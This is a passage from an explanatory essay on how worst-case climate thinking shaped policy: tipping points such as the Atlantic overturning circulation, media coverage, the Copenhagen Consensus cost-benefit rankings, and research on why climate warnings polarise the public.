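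The second Trump administration undid most of the American work within months. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap", and told it to remove climate change from its plans and mission statements. The Pentagon cancelled research on how climate change affects conflict. That month, the intelligence agencies omitted climate change from their annual threat assessment, which had included it for more than a decade. But Hegseth's instructions allowed the armed forces to assess weather risks and make their bases more resilient.

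### Was it the mandate or the low cost?

These institutions may have accepted worst-case thinking about the climate because preparing for bad cases is their job. Munich Re was studying climate change decades before governments set a temperature limit, and the retired officers considered it normal to act on incomplete evidence. Hegseth's exemption for bases also fits this explanation, since even an administration hostile to climate policy wants to keep its runways from flooding.

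But a duty to prepare for the worst doesn't determine which dangers officials will take seriously. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that after the September 2001 attacks, Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to treat a 1% chance of al-Qaeda obtaining a nuclear weapon as a certainty when choosing a response. The Bush administration never applied that rule to the climate, and it rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England are both responsible for financial stability, but the Federal Reserve left the NGFS as outside its mandate, while the Bank of England cites its mandate as the reason for its climate work.

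Worst-case thinking went as far as it did because it required little of the institutions that adopted it. Congress followed the officers' advice on planning but not on emissions. Insurers left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance when membership became legally risky. The American armed forces, among the world's largest institutional users of oil, had helped to exempt the fuel used in many military operations from countries' targets during the Kyoto negotiations. The army's 2022 target and the ECB's new terms for bonds are small exceptions.

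Supervisors do impose expensive measures, such as the Solvency II requirement that insurers set aside large sums for storms that will probably never come. They demand this because the loss would fall on the insurer itself, possibly within a year. Most climate damage will come later and fall on other people, and a bank supervisor has no power to tax carbon. In the Bank of England's hottest scenario, insurers stay in business by raising prices and withdrawing cover, and the 7% of households left without insurance bear the losses themselves.

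## Did warnings of tipping points change policy or only headlines?

Most of the scenarios that banks and their supervisors used left out tipping points, the levels of warming beyond which changes in part of the climate system sustain themselves. Scientists had been warning about these for nearly two decades. The phrase came from 1950s research on white families leaving American neighbourhoods as black families moved in, and Malcolm Gladwell's book *The Tipping Point* made it famous in 2000. The climate scientist James Hansen applied it to warming in a 2005 lecture. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) argues that Hansen and other early users chose the phrase to create urgency, and that it spread through talks and newspapers before it became a concept in peer-reviewed research.

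Tipping points gave the tail argument something that Weitzman's probability curves lacked, a physical account of how a catastrophe would happen.

### How the Atlantic circulation could collapse

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Melting ice and extra rain add fresh water, which makes the surface water lighter and slows the sinking. A slower circulation brings less salt from the south, so the northern water becomes even fresher.

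The oceanographer Henry Stommel described this feedback with a simple model in 1961. Let q be the strength of the circulation as a fraction of its strength with no added fresh water, and let s be the amount by which dilution weakens it, so that q = 1 − s. The circulation also carries the diluted water away, so in a steady state the supply of fresh water, F, equals q × s, or q(1 − q). If F is 0.16, q is 0.8, and if F is 0.24, q is 0.6. The circulation can carry away at most 0.25, when q is 0.5, and it collapses if F rises any higher. Lowering F to 0.24 doesn't restart it, because there is no longer a strong current to bring salt north. In this model, the circulation restarts only if the extra fresh water stops altogether.

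Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, describe such feedbacks with a number g, the further change that one unit of change causes. A disturbance dies away if g is below 1 and grows without any further push if g is above 1. When g is 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to less than 1% of its original size in seven steps, but when g is 0.9, this takes 44 steps. Slow recovery might therefore warn that a system is close to tipping. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used statistical signs of slowing recovery in North Atlantic temperatures to predict a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation around the middle of this century. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, caution that such signals can have other explanations.

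Nobody knows the AMOC's threshold precisely. Van Westen (2026) cites an estimate of 4°C of warming, with a range from 1.4°C, roughly today's level, to 8°C. In 2021, the IPCC judged with medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2025, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined climate model runs that continue past 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the high-emission runs and 25% of the low-emission runs.

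There may be no single threshold to find. Kopp and colleagues point out that in at least one climate model, the AMOC sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, explain that a system can also cross a threshold without tipping if it responds slowly and the temperature soon falls again. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, note that fast enough change can tip a system that never crosses the threshold.

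### The main papers

In 2008 Tim Lenton and colleagues published the paper that established the study of climate tipping points. They reviewed large parts of the climate system that a small change might switch into a different state, including the AMOC, the Amazon rainforest and the ice sheets. They admitted that few tipping points were convincingly established, and justified the review by citing "increasing political demand to define and justify binding temperature targets". The European Union had adopted its 2°C limit 12 years earlier, so existing policy helped prompt this research.

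In August 2018, Will Steffen and colleagues asked whether one tipping point could set off others. They suggested that feedbacks might push the planet past a threshold, possibly at around 2°C of warming, after which it would keep warming even as people cut emissions and eventually settle at 4°C to 5°C. They called this state "Hothouse Earth". The feedbacks they could quantify would add only about 0.5°C by 2100. The rest of the warming depended on slower changes over centuries, whose size they could not estimate. They presented the threshold as a possibility that needed research.

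David Armstrong McKay and colleagues updated the 2008 review in 2022, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. Some of their estimates were:

| Change | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die-off of tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1–2°C | About 10 years |
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C | 1,000–15,000 years |
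| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1–3°C | 500–13,000 years |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2–6°C | 50–200 years |
| Collapse of the AMOC | 4°C | 1.4–8°C | 15–300 years |

In "Climate Endgame", published the same year, Luke Kemp and colleagues asked whether warming could cause worldwide social collapse or even human extinction, and complained that researchers had hardly studied the question. They gave no probability for either outcome. They proposed research on how warming might kill people on a huge scale and how one failure might cause others. They also wanted an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, which the IPCC has not commissioned. Critics worried that emphasizing extremes could harm democratic climate policy. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, denied that the two were in tension.

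These papers moved away from the original tail argument about improbable outcomes. In *Climate Tipping Points — Too Risky to Bet Against*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) wrote that some economists had found 3°C of warming optimal because they assumed tipping points were very unlikely. The paper argued that if tipping points were fairly likely, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also support the 1.5°C limit. This case is easier to make to a finance ministry than Weitzman's, but it requires better evidence about probability, which does not exist for the AMOC.

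### What the newspapers made of it

The "Hothouse Earth" paper received enormous coverage. Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, complained that much of the coverage suggested an imminent and unavoidable catastrophe, although the paper was an essay based on existing research and far more cautious. He was giving his impression rather than a count of articles. Some of the best-known headlines did convey uncertainty. The Guardian wrote that a domino effect "could" move Earth into a hothouse state, and the BBC wrote of "risks". But readers would not learn from even these headlines that the process might take centuries.

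Kopp and colleagues found that news articles and scientific papers often used phrases such as "the 1.5°C tipping point", which present a negotiated limit as a physical one. They also cite interviews and a survey from 2017 in which many participants in the UN climate negotiations made the same mistake.

Coverage of the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* shows how the condition attached to a warning can disappear. More than 160 scientists contributed to the report, which mainly found that warm-water coral reefs had reached the first tipping point, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025). Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth’s first climate tipping point* (2025) announced that the planet had "officially passed" it. Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) said in its first sentence that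 the reefs would be lost "unless global warming is reversed", which implies that a return was still possible. The Guardian's *Planet’s 1st Climate Tipping Point Reached* said near the top that reefs would not survive at any meaningful scale unless warming fell to 1.2°C, and mentioned that some experts disagreed. The scientists themselves chose to announce a "first tipping point", so the drama did not come only from journalists.

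### School strikes and emergency declarations

Greta Thunberg began her school strike in Stockholm two weeks after the "Hothouse Earth" paper came out, and Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, launched that October. Thunberg had worried about the climate for years, and Extinction Rebellion's founders had started planning in the spring, so the paper did not create either of them. But tipping points gave campaigners a reason for a deadline. In April 2019 Thunberg told British MPs that by about 2030 humanity would set off an irreversible chain reaction, probably ending civilisation as we know it, unless emissions had at least halved. The IPCC had found that emissions needed to fall by about 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, but it had not predicted a chain reaction if they didn't.

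Extinction Rebellion's first demand was that the government declare a climate emergency. The House of Commons declared one on 1 May 2019, after protests that blocked parts of central London. Ireland's parliament followed that month, Canada's in June and the European Parliament in November. More than 2,000 national and local bodies have now done the same.

Lenton and his colleagues came to the campaigners' support only that November. "The simple version is the schoolkids are right", Lenton said, as Common Dreams (2019) reported. They also offered a formula for an emergency:

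E = p × D × τ/T

Here p is the probability of the harm, D is the damage, τ is the time needed to respond and T is the time left. If τ is greater than T, it is already too late to prevent the harm. They thought that reaching net zero would take at least 30 years and that T might be close to zero.

The formula rightly treats delay as part of the danger, but it cannot be used to show that there is an emergency unless someone knows T, the time left before the threshold is reached. If the world warms by 0.2°C a decade from 1.4°C, T is zero for an AMOC threshold of 1.4°C, 130 years for 4°C and 330 years for 8°C. With τ at 30 years, τ/T is infinite, 0.23 or 0.09, respectively.

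Most of the declarations, including the British House of Commons motion, had no legal force. Britain adopted its net-zero target the following month, but the declaration itself is unlikely to have had much influence, because the government had asked the Committee on Climate Change for advice on a stricter target in October 2018, and the committee recommended net zero the day after the Commons vote. The protests may have made the target easier to pass. In Canada, the government approved an expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline one day after the Canadian House of Commons declared an emergency.

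Some local councils took their declarations more seriously. North Somerset Council in England declared an emergency in 2019, and in 2020 it refused to let Bristol Airport expand, partly because of the emissions. Planning inspectors overruled the council in 2022 because national policy favoured the expansion and left aviation emissions to ministers.

### Research money and security planning

Tipping-point warnings had a much clearer effect on research budgets. A 2018 European Union research call funded three projects on the subject. One was COMFORT, whose joint activities included a *Science-2-Policy workshop on tipping points in the Earth Systems*. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, committed £81 million over five years to an early warning system for tipping points. Its researchers are focusing on the Greenland ice sheet and the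 ocean currents south of it. ARIA would hardly have built this programme without the warnings, so they did influence a spending decision, though the sum is small for a national government.

The value of an early warning depends on what a government would do with it. Kopp and colleagues note that coastal planners can already build for rapid ice loss, but that for most other tipping points the only proposed responses are faster emissions cuts and forms of geoengineering. ARIA is also funding geoengineering research, partly because of tipping points.

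Iceland made the most notable decision about a single tipping point. In 2025 its government put the possible collapse of the AMOC before its National Security Council. The climate minister, Johann Pall Johannsson, called it "a direct threat to our national resilience and security" and said the council had never considered a specific climate phenomenon as a possible existential threat (Radio Canada International, *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current’s possible collapse*, 2025). The decision lets ministries coordinate their plans for food, energy and transport (CleanTechnica, *Iceland Warns Slower AMOC Is A Security Threat To The Nation*, 2025), and they are assessing the risks and planning for the worst case (To Vima, *Iceland Labels Atlantic Current Collapse a National Security Threat*).

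Icelanders had an unusually direct reason to act, because a collapse could bring sea ice to their ports and ruin their farming. But Iceland emits far too little for its own cuts to prevent a collapse, so its decision is about preparing for one. Governments elsewhere in northern Europe are considering the same risk in their adaptation plans, according to Down To Earth's *Another Ice Age?*.

International negotiations have mostly produced wording about tipping points rather than policy. In 2022 governments at the UN climate summit in Egypt recognised the need to understand tipping points better. Before the 2025 summit in Brazil, Lenton and others asked governments to keep any overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible, and Sustainability Online's *Experts in climate ‘tipping points’ outline goals for COP30* reports that they supplied a checklist of actions. Governments at that summit did not agree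 a plan to phase out fossil fuels. In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a non-binding brief on tipping points. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026), the brief presents them as a unique challenge for global governance.

Researchers in the field don't claim much more than this. Global Tipping Points' *Final remarks* (2023) says that growing attention to tipping points in IPCC reports had "limited effect on policy making processes". Global Tipping Points (2025) still placed tipping-point governance in an "early agenda-setting phase". These researchers would have liked to report more success, so their assessment is fairly convincing.

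### The dispute over the label

Kopp and colleagues think the phrase "tipping point" is part of the problem. People expect a tipping point to be sudden and hard to reverse, but an ice sheet can take thousands of years to melt. Arctic summer sea ice, the first tipping point climate scientists proposed, seems to shrink in proportion to warming and could recover. Researchers have since applied the term to electric cars, migration and food waste.

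They also doubt that the phrase "tipping point" leads to action. Governments tend to change policy after a visible crisis, such as a flood, and a tipping point may be hard to recognise while it is happening. Kopp told Grist that there will never be a day when people announce that West Antarctica's ice is collapsing and decide to act. He also fears that people who believe 1.5°C is a tipping point will stop trusting scientists if the world passes it and nothing obvious happens. He would prefer a phrase such as "potential surprises".

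Lenton replied in an email to Grist that tipping points "are real and are well established", and that the critics had misrepresented efforts to define them. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risk. He and his co-authors on the Abrams paper later conceded that people often use the term imprecisely, and proposed reserving it for changes with self-reinforcing feedbacks, a threshold, and effects that are hard to reverse. Börner and Dijkstra would drop the last condition, so even researchers who want to keep the term disagree about what it covers. Börner and Dijkstra also warn that loose use could discredit the term, as it did catastrophe theory, a mathematical fashion of the 1970s.

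The critics are right that the definition is muddled, but their evidence about persuasion is weaker. They acknowledge that few studies have tested whether talk of tipping points motivates people, and present the loss of trust as a hypothesis. They are also a little unfair to the 2022 paper when they say it found nothing physically special about 1.5°C. Its best estimates of the tipping thresholds for coral reefs and two ice sheets were all exactly 1.5°C, though the ranges were wide enough to make that precision misleading.

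The advice to be specific has better support. Iceland's ministers responded to the possible failure of one ocean current, which would have known consequences for the country's harbours and farms. ARIA chose two systems that its researchers could measure.

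## What did the cost-benefit critics argue, and who listened?

Many people agree that humans are warming the planet but don't think the worst outcomes should determine how much to spend on addressing it. These critics want different things, though campaigners often treat them as one camp.

Economists such as Nordhaus and Richard Tol think climate change will do serious harm and that governments should put a moderate price on carbon. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, thinks most of the money for climate policy would do more good if spent on fighting malnutrition or disease. Reason's *Skeptical Environmentalist* quotes him summarizing his position on warming as "it's not the end of the world". "Lukewarmers" expect less warming than the IPCC does, or less harm from it, and mostly see no need for a carbon price.

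Of these critics, only the lukewarmers dispute the physical basis of the tail argument. In 2018 Nic Lewis and the climatologist Judith Curry used the warming since the nineteenth century to estimate a climate sensitivity of about 1.5°C, below the IPCC's range. Most climate scientists think this method underestimates sensitivity, because the oceans have so far warmed in a pattern that holds temperatures down. If Lewis and Curry are right, 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 2°C instead of 4°C. But the tail argument can hold even if they are probably right. Someone who gives them an 80% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the estimate in *Climate Shock* of a 10% chance of more than 6°C, would still put the chance of that much warming at 2%.

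### How the Copenhagen panels ranked climate policy

In 2004 Lomborg brought eight eminent economists to Copenhagen and asked how governments should spend an extra $50 billion to improve the world. According to the panel's statement, published by Copenhagen Consensus, specialists wrote a paper on each of ten problems, and two critics responded to each paper. Each economist then ranked 17 proposals, and the median of their rankings became the official list. Controlling HIV/AIDS came first, and the three climate proposals came last.

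The economist William Cline had written the climate paper. His estimates, in present values, come from an excerpt published by Lomborg and Cline, in *Bjorn Lomborg and climate change mitigation*:

| Proposal | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per dollar | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal carbon tax | $128 trillion | $271 trillion | 2.1 | 15 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $94 trillion | $166 trillion | 1.8 | 16 |
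| "Value-at-risk" carbon tax | $458 trillion | $1,749 trillion | 3.8 | 17 |

Of the three proposals, the value-at-risk tax was the one aimed at catastrophe. Cline calculated it for a climate sensitivity of 9.3°C, the top of a 95% range. At that sensitivity, the world would warm by 15°C by 2300 without any policy and lose 68% of its output. The panel therefore ranked this tax last, although it had the highest benefit-cost ratio of the three.

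The discount rate explains much of this. Cline discounted future damage at about 1.5% a year in total. Nancy Stokey of the University of Chicago, who sat on the panel, preferred 5% and a horizon of 100 years. Stokey (2004) reports in *Ranking the Opportunities* that all three proposals then return much less than they cost. Damage a century from now counts for about one-thirtieth as much at 5% as at 1.5%. Her horizon also excluded most of the damage in Cline's worst case, which occurs after the first century. Even on Cline's figures, the optimal tax stops paying for itself at a discount rate of about 2.5%, and the value-at-risk tax at about 3%.

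The panel had a better reason to distrust the 3.8, though. That return assumes a climate sensitivity of 9.3°C, but the tail argument requires weighting that case by its probability. If sensitivity turned out to be 3°C, much of the $458 trillion would be wasted.

The fixed budget also favoured other proposals. The optimal carbon tax would cost more than 2,500 times the panel's $50 billion. In *Seeking a global solution*, Sachs argued that such a small sum inherently favours cheap, specific projects, and complained that the panel had no natural scientists and only five days to consider 32 proposals. The Minneapolis Fed's *Giving Aid Effectively* explains that a fixed budget can also exclude projects that are worth their cost. But the panel also judged that the climate proposals would probably cost more than they returned. It expressed interest in a carbon tax that started low and rose, which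 was close to what Nordhaus wanted, but left it unranked because nobody had presented it in detail.

The economists departed from the benefit-cost ratios to prevent a different catastrophe. They ranked fighting AIDS above free trade, although free trade had a higher return. In *Setting Global Priorities* (Clement 2004), Stokey said that some countries "could more or less collapse" from the epidemic within five to ten years, while delaying free trade would cause no disaster.

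### The tail in the 2008 climate paper

Lomborg repeated the exercise in 2008 with a budget of $75 billion over four years. The climate paper, *The Challenge of Global Warming* (Yohe, Tol and colleagues, 2008), used a discount rate of 5% falling to 4%, so its results did not depend on Stern's low rate.

| Policy | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Emissions cuts with a fixed annual budget | 0.9 |
| The same, plus energy research | 2.1 |
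| The same, plus research and health measures in poor countries | 2.7 |
| Emissions cuts timed to cost least | 3.3 |
| The same, with uncertain climate sensitivity | 6.9 |

Emissions cuts alone failed the cost-benefit test largely because of how Yohe and colleagues interpreted the panel's budget. They assumed that governments would spend about 0.05% of world output every year and that only rich countries would cut emissions. Spending the same total when cuts were cheapest, and in all countries, raised the benefit-cost ratio from 0.9 to 3.3.

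The last row of the table is a modest version of the tail argument. Yohe and colleagues replaced a single climate sensitivity of 3°C with eight values from 0.5°C to 7.5°C, with probabilities consistent with estimates by Weitzman. The average is still 3.0°C, but the benefit doubled because the extra damage at high sensitivities far outweighs the damage avoided at low ones, even though values of 5.5°C or more have less than a 10% chance. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) later made the same general point in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*. The argument doesn't depend on infinite losses or near-zero discount rates, though the 6.9 does depend on ideal timing, which Yohe and colleagues admitted might be unrealistic.

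The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2008) still ranked emissions cuts alone 30th and last, and cuts combined with research 29th, citing their "very poor benefit/cost ratio", although the paper had given the combination a ratio of 2.1. The panel dropped the broader package because other proposals already included adaptation. Energy research on its own came 14th, based on another economist's estimate that it could return 11 times its cost, but the budget covered only the first 13 proposals.

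Yohe and Lomborg then quarrelled in public about how Lomborg had used the paper. In a joint statement, *It's not about us* (Lomborg and Yohe 2008), they withdrew their attacks on each other's motives and agreed that the world needed some combination of emissions cuts, research and adaptation.

In 2009 Lomborg asked a panel how to spend up to $250 billion a year on climate change alone, so climate proposals no longer competed with malaria and vitamin programs for the money. The panel still ranked carbon taxes near the bottom. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate* gives first place to research into whitening clouds over the sea, a form of geoengineering.

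### The strongest objections

If a small chance of ruin justifies priority, then pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war deserve priority too. Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen dangers were comparable with worst-case climate change. But in one example he calculated that a danger deserved 83% of a society's consumption, and no society could give that much to each of six. It makes more sense to compare how much harm each extra dollar prevents, counting unlikely harm in proportion to its probability. *Extreme risks*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out that if damage rises with the square of warming, a 10% chance of 6.4°C is about as bad as a certain 2°C. Comparing dangers this way answers the objection, but it makes the tail argument part of cost-benefit analysis instead of a reason to abandon it.

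Precaution can also be dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that protecting against one risk often increases another. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany hurried to close its nuclear plants and burned more coal than it otherwise would have. Geoengineering, which Lomborg's panel liked, is another example. Yohe and colleagues warned that it could have very large unintended consequences and that a medium-sized country could deploy it alone.

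This objection applies much less to a carbon price, because a government can repeal it and its cost has a limit. In the version of DICE mentioned earlier, eliminating emissions costs 7.4% of output, which is serious but not ruinous. This reply is weaker for poor countries, where expensive energy can lead to deaths.

Lomborg's favourite objection is opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the money could have bought. Yohe and colleagues themselves estimated that $1 billion spent on bed nets and treatment for diarrhoea would bring benefits of $409 billion. No climate policy in their paper came close to that return, whether or not the estimate included a small chance of catastrophe. But such health projects are small, and once every family has a net, the next billion does far less good. Sachs also pointed out that rich countries had already promised enough aid to pay for both health and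 climate policy.

Delaying a health programme also does irreversible harm when children die of malaria in the meantime. This weakens the argument, often made by defenders of climate spending, that a health programme can start later but a lost ice sheet can't be restored.

### The Gates memorandum

Bill Gates, who has spent billions on global health and clean energy, made the opportunity-cost case to a much larger audience. In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, he published a memo criticising a "doomsday" outlook. He wrote that climate change would hurt the poor most but would not end humanity, and that leaders should judge policies by their effect on human welfare more than on temperature. He told reporters he would accept another 0.1°C of warming in exchange for eradicating malaria.

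The arithmetic is reasonable. Preventing 0.1°C of warming means avoiding about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $20 a tonne, the carbon price in the 2008 paper, that costs $4.4 trillion. The 2004 panel would have spent $13 billion on malaria, according to Copenhagen Consensus' *HIV/AIDS, Hunger, Free Trade and Malaria Top Experts’ List* (2004). But no government was offering to spend money on malaria instead of on cutting emissions.

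Sachs called the memorandum vague and unhelpful, and again saw no reason to set poverty against climate policy. President Trump claimed that Gates had admitted to being wrong about climate change, but Gates called this a misreading. Trump had already begun withdrawing from the Paris Agreement in January, so Gates can't have persuaded him. His administration had also closed the US aid agency, which had paid for many of the health programmes that Gates wanted to protect.

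The memorandum is a good reply to people who say that climate change will certainly destroy civilisation, but a weak one to Weitzman, because Gates reasoned from the warming that scientists consider likely by 2100, about 2°C to 3°C.

### Were officials persuaded?

One way to tell whether officials listened is to check what they had decided before they heard the argument and whether they also accepted the parts they didn't like.

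Tony Abbott's government in Australia fails on both counts. In July 2014 it repealed the country's carbon price, which was about A$24 a tonne, close to the $20 that Yohe, Tol and colleagues had favoured. In 2015 it cut foreign aid by about a fifth, although the Copenhagen panels had recommended spending more on the world's poor. In April that year it offered A$4 million for the University of Western Australia to host a research centre modelled on Lomborg's. The university accepted, then returned the money in May after protests by staff and students. Flinders University considered taking the centre, but by October Malcolm Turnbull had replaced Abbott as prime minister and the government had withdrawn the offer. Denmark's government had also cut aid in 2002, the year it appointed Lomborg to run the institute that organised the first panel.

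The US government used lukewarmers in much the same way. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers who doubted the scientific consensus to review the evidence on climate change: Curry, the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. Their report that July argued that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, then cited it to justify his plan to repeal the endangerment finding, according to District Energy (2026).

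On his first day in office, before Wright convened the group, Trump ordered EPA to reconsider the finding. In emails from June 2025, published by the Environmental Defense Fund, members of the group discussed which statements in an official climate assessment they could "refute". The fund, which sued the Energy Department, claims the emails show that members knew their aim was to "call into question" the basis for EPA's finding, according to E&E News' *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*.

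Tol criticized the climate working group's report. NationofChange's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026) quotes his verdict, "Not your best work", and reports Spencer's surprise that Tol was not on "our side". Tol was one of the 85 scientific commenters who joined a critique of the report.

On 30 January 2026 a federal judge, William Young, ruled that the group was an advisory committee and was legally required to hold open meetings and make its records public. It had met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* notes that Young thought disclosure of the group's records had remedied the harm, and that he dismissed EPA from the case for lack of evidence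 that it had broken this law. He did not rule on whether the group's science was right.

EPA repealed the finding two weeks later and dropped the report from its case, according to DeSmog's *Trump EPA Abandons Climate Working Group Report in Endangerment Finding Repeal* (2026). If the report had persuaded EPA, dropping it should have made the agency reconsider. It went ahead with the repeal anyway, so it evidently hadn't needed the report to decide.

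Governments that accepted the tail argument don't do much better on the same test. The European Union adopted its 2°C limit nine years before its ministers offered a cost-benefit case for it. Canada's government declared a climate emergency and approved a pipeline expansion the next day. Weitzman's argument supports research into geoengineering, which many environmentalists dislike, but few governments that speak of catastrophe have paid for it, apart from Britain through ARIA. The British committee that recommended an 80% cut is a better example of persuasion, because it set a separate limit on the chance of extreme warming and then raised an existing target. Its 2°C test alone might have been enough to justify the increase, though.

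Changing sides at some personal cost is stronger evidence of persuasion. Jerry Taylor did so, partly because of the insurance argument.

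## Why do warnings of climate catastrophe divide the public?

Few people change sides on climate change as Jerry Taylor did. Most American politicians and many of their voters hold their party's view, and they disagree about whether warming is dangerous at all, let alone how much to spend on preventing its worst outcomes. The best-known study of whether education in science narrows this disagreement found that people with more scientific education were more divided.

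### Cultural cognition

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change between 0 and 10. They also tested people's knowledge of basic science and their numeracy, or skill with numbers. One question gave the price of a bat and a ball together as $1.10, with the bat costing $1 more than the ball, and asked what the ball cost. (The answer is 5 cents, though many people say 10.)

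People with higher science literacy and numeracy were slightly less concerned about climate change. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If people underestimated the danger because they didn't understand the science, concern should have risen with knowledge.

Kahan and colleagues favoured another explanation, cultural cognition, which is the tendency to judge evidence of risk by what it implies for the values of one's own group. They compared "hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike government interference, with "egalitarian communitarians", who want less inequality and more collective provision. On average, the hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 and the egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. Concern rose with scientific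 and numerical skill among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the most skilled people were the most divided. The same pattern appeared with nuclear power.

Kahan and colleagues suggested that it makes sense for individuals to believe what their friends believe about climate change. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but he can lose friends over it. Workers at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City might shun a colleague who worries about warming, and English professors in Boston might shun one who calls it a hoax. People who are good with evidence are also better at finding reasons to agree with their friends. In Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia similarly said that some of the most science-literate critics listen to experts only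 to come up with counterarguments.

Popular accounts of the study often exaggerate the role of skill. A correlation of −0.12 means skill accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in concern among the individualists. The gap between the two groups, more than four points, is a much larger effect. A single survey also can't show that reasoning causes the division. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

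### Bias or trust?

The experiments have only partly supported it. In the original experiment, Kahan and other colleagues showed people a table of results from a fictitious study of gun control. Numerate people usually read the table more accurately than others, but they lost this advantage when the correct answer went against their politics.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five topics, none of them climate change. People showed some bias: they were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. But numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts by other teams: six had failed, three had produced mixed results and one,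 an Australian study of climate risk, had succeeded. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports another climate experiment. It again found that people judged studies by their existing attitudes, but it could not settle whether numeracy affected this bias.

So people seem to favour evidence that suits them, but it is doubtful that cleverness makes them more likely to do so. The pattern in the 2012 survey could have another cause. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that people who reason well may rely more on their existing beliefs, which depend on the sources they trust.

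Differences in trust alone can divide people who start out in agreement. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that warming is dangerous, and then hear scientists warn that it is. The first thinks scientists would be 90% likely to give this warning if the danger were real and 10% likely if it weren't. She should raise her estimate to 90%. The second accepts the 90% figure but suspects that scientists would be 80% likely to give the warning even if there were no danger. He should raise his estimate only to 53%. They end up 37 points apart, although both have reasoned correctly from what they believed about scientists. People who follow the news closely hear more from the sources they trust, which could make the best-informed people the most divided.

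Whichever explanation is right, a new report full of evidence won't do much to persuade the second person. A messenger he trusts might persuade him, and Kahan and colleagues also recommended using communicators from different cultural groups.

### Solution aversion

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay tested this idea in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), people read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then about a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market and new technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats. But in a study of violent burglary,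 supporters of gun control played down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, so the tendency isn't confined to conservatives.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 people each. If 150 people had split evenly by party and by policy, each of the two Republican percentages would come from about 37 people, and the true difference could be from about 12 to 54 points. In a later experiment by Kahan and colleagues, with about 3,000 people in the United States and England, reading about geoengineering made people less divided along cultural lines over whether a study of climate change was sound. This result fits the same idea.

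Solution aversion is a particular problem for the tail argument, because the worse the possible outcome, the more drastic the remedy people expect. In a review of experiments on climate persuasion, Rode and Ditto (2021) note that the usual remedies involve government intervention, which conflicts with a belief in small government. Campbell and Kay used a carbon tax, which economists consider the market-friendly policy, as an example of a policy Republicans dislike. That dislike may be one reason Taylor found so few Republican votes for the tax.

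### Party leaders and organised opposition

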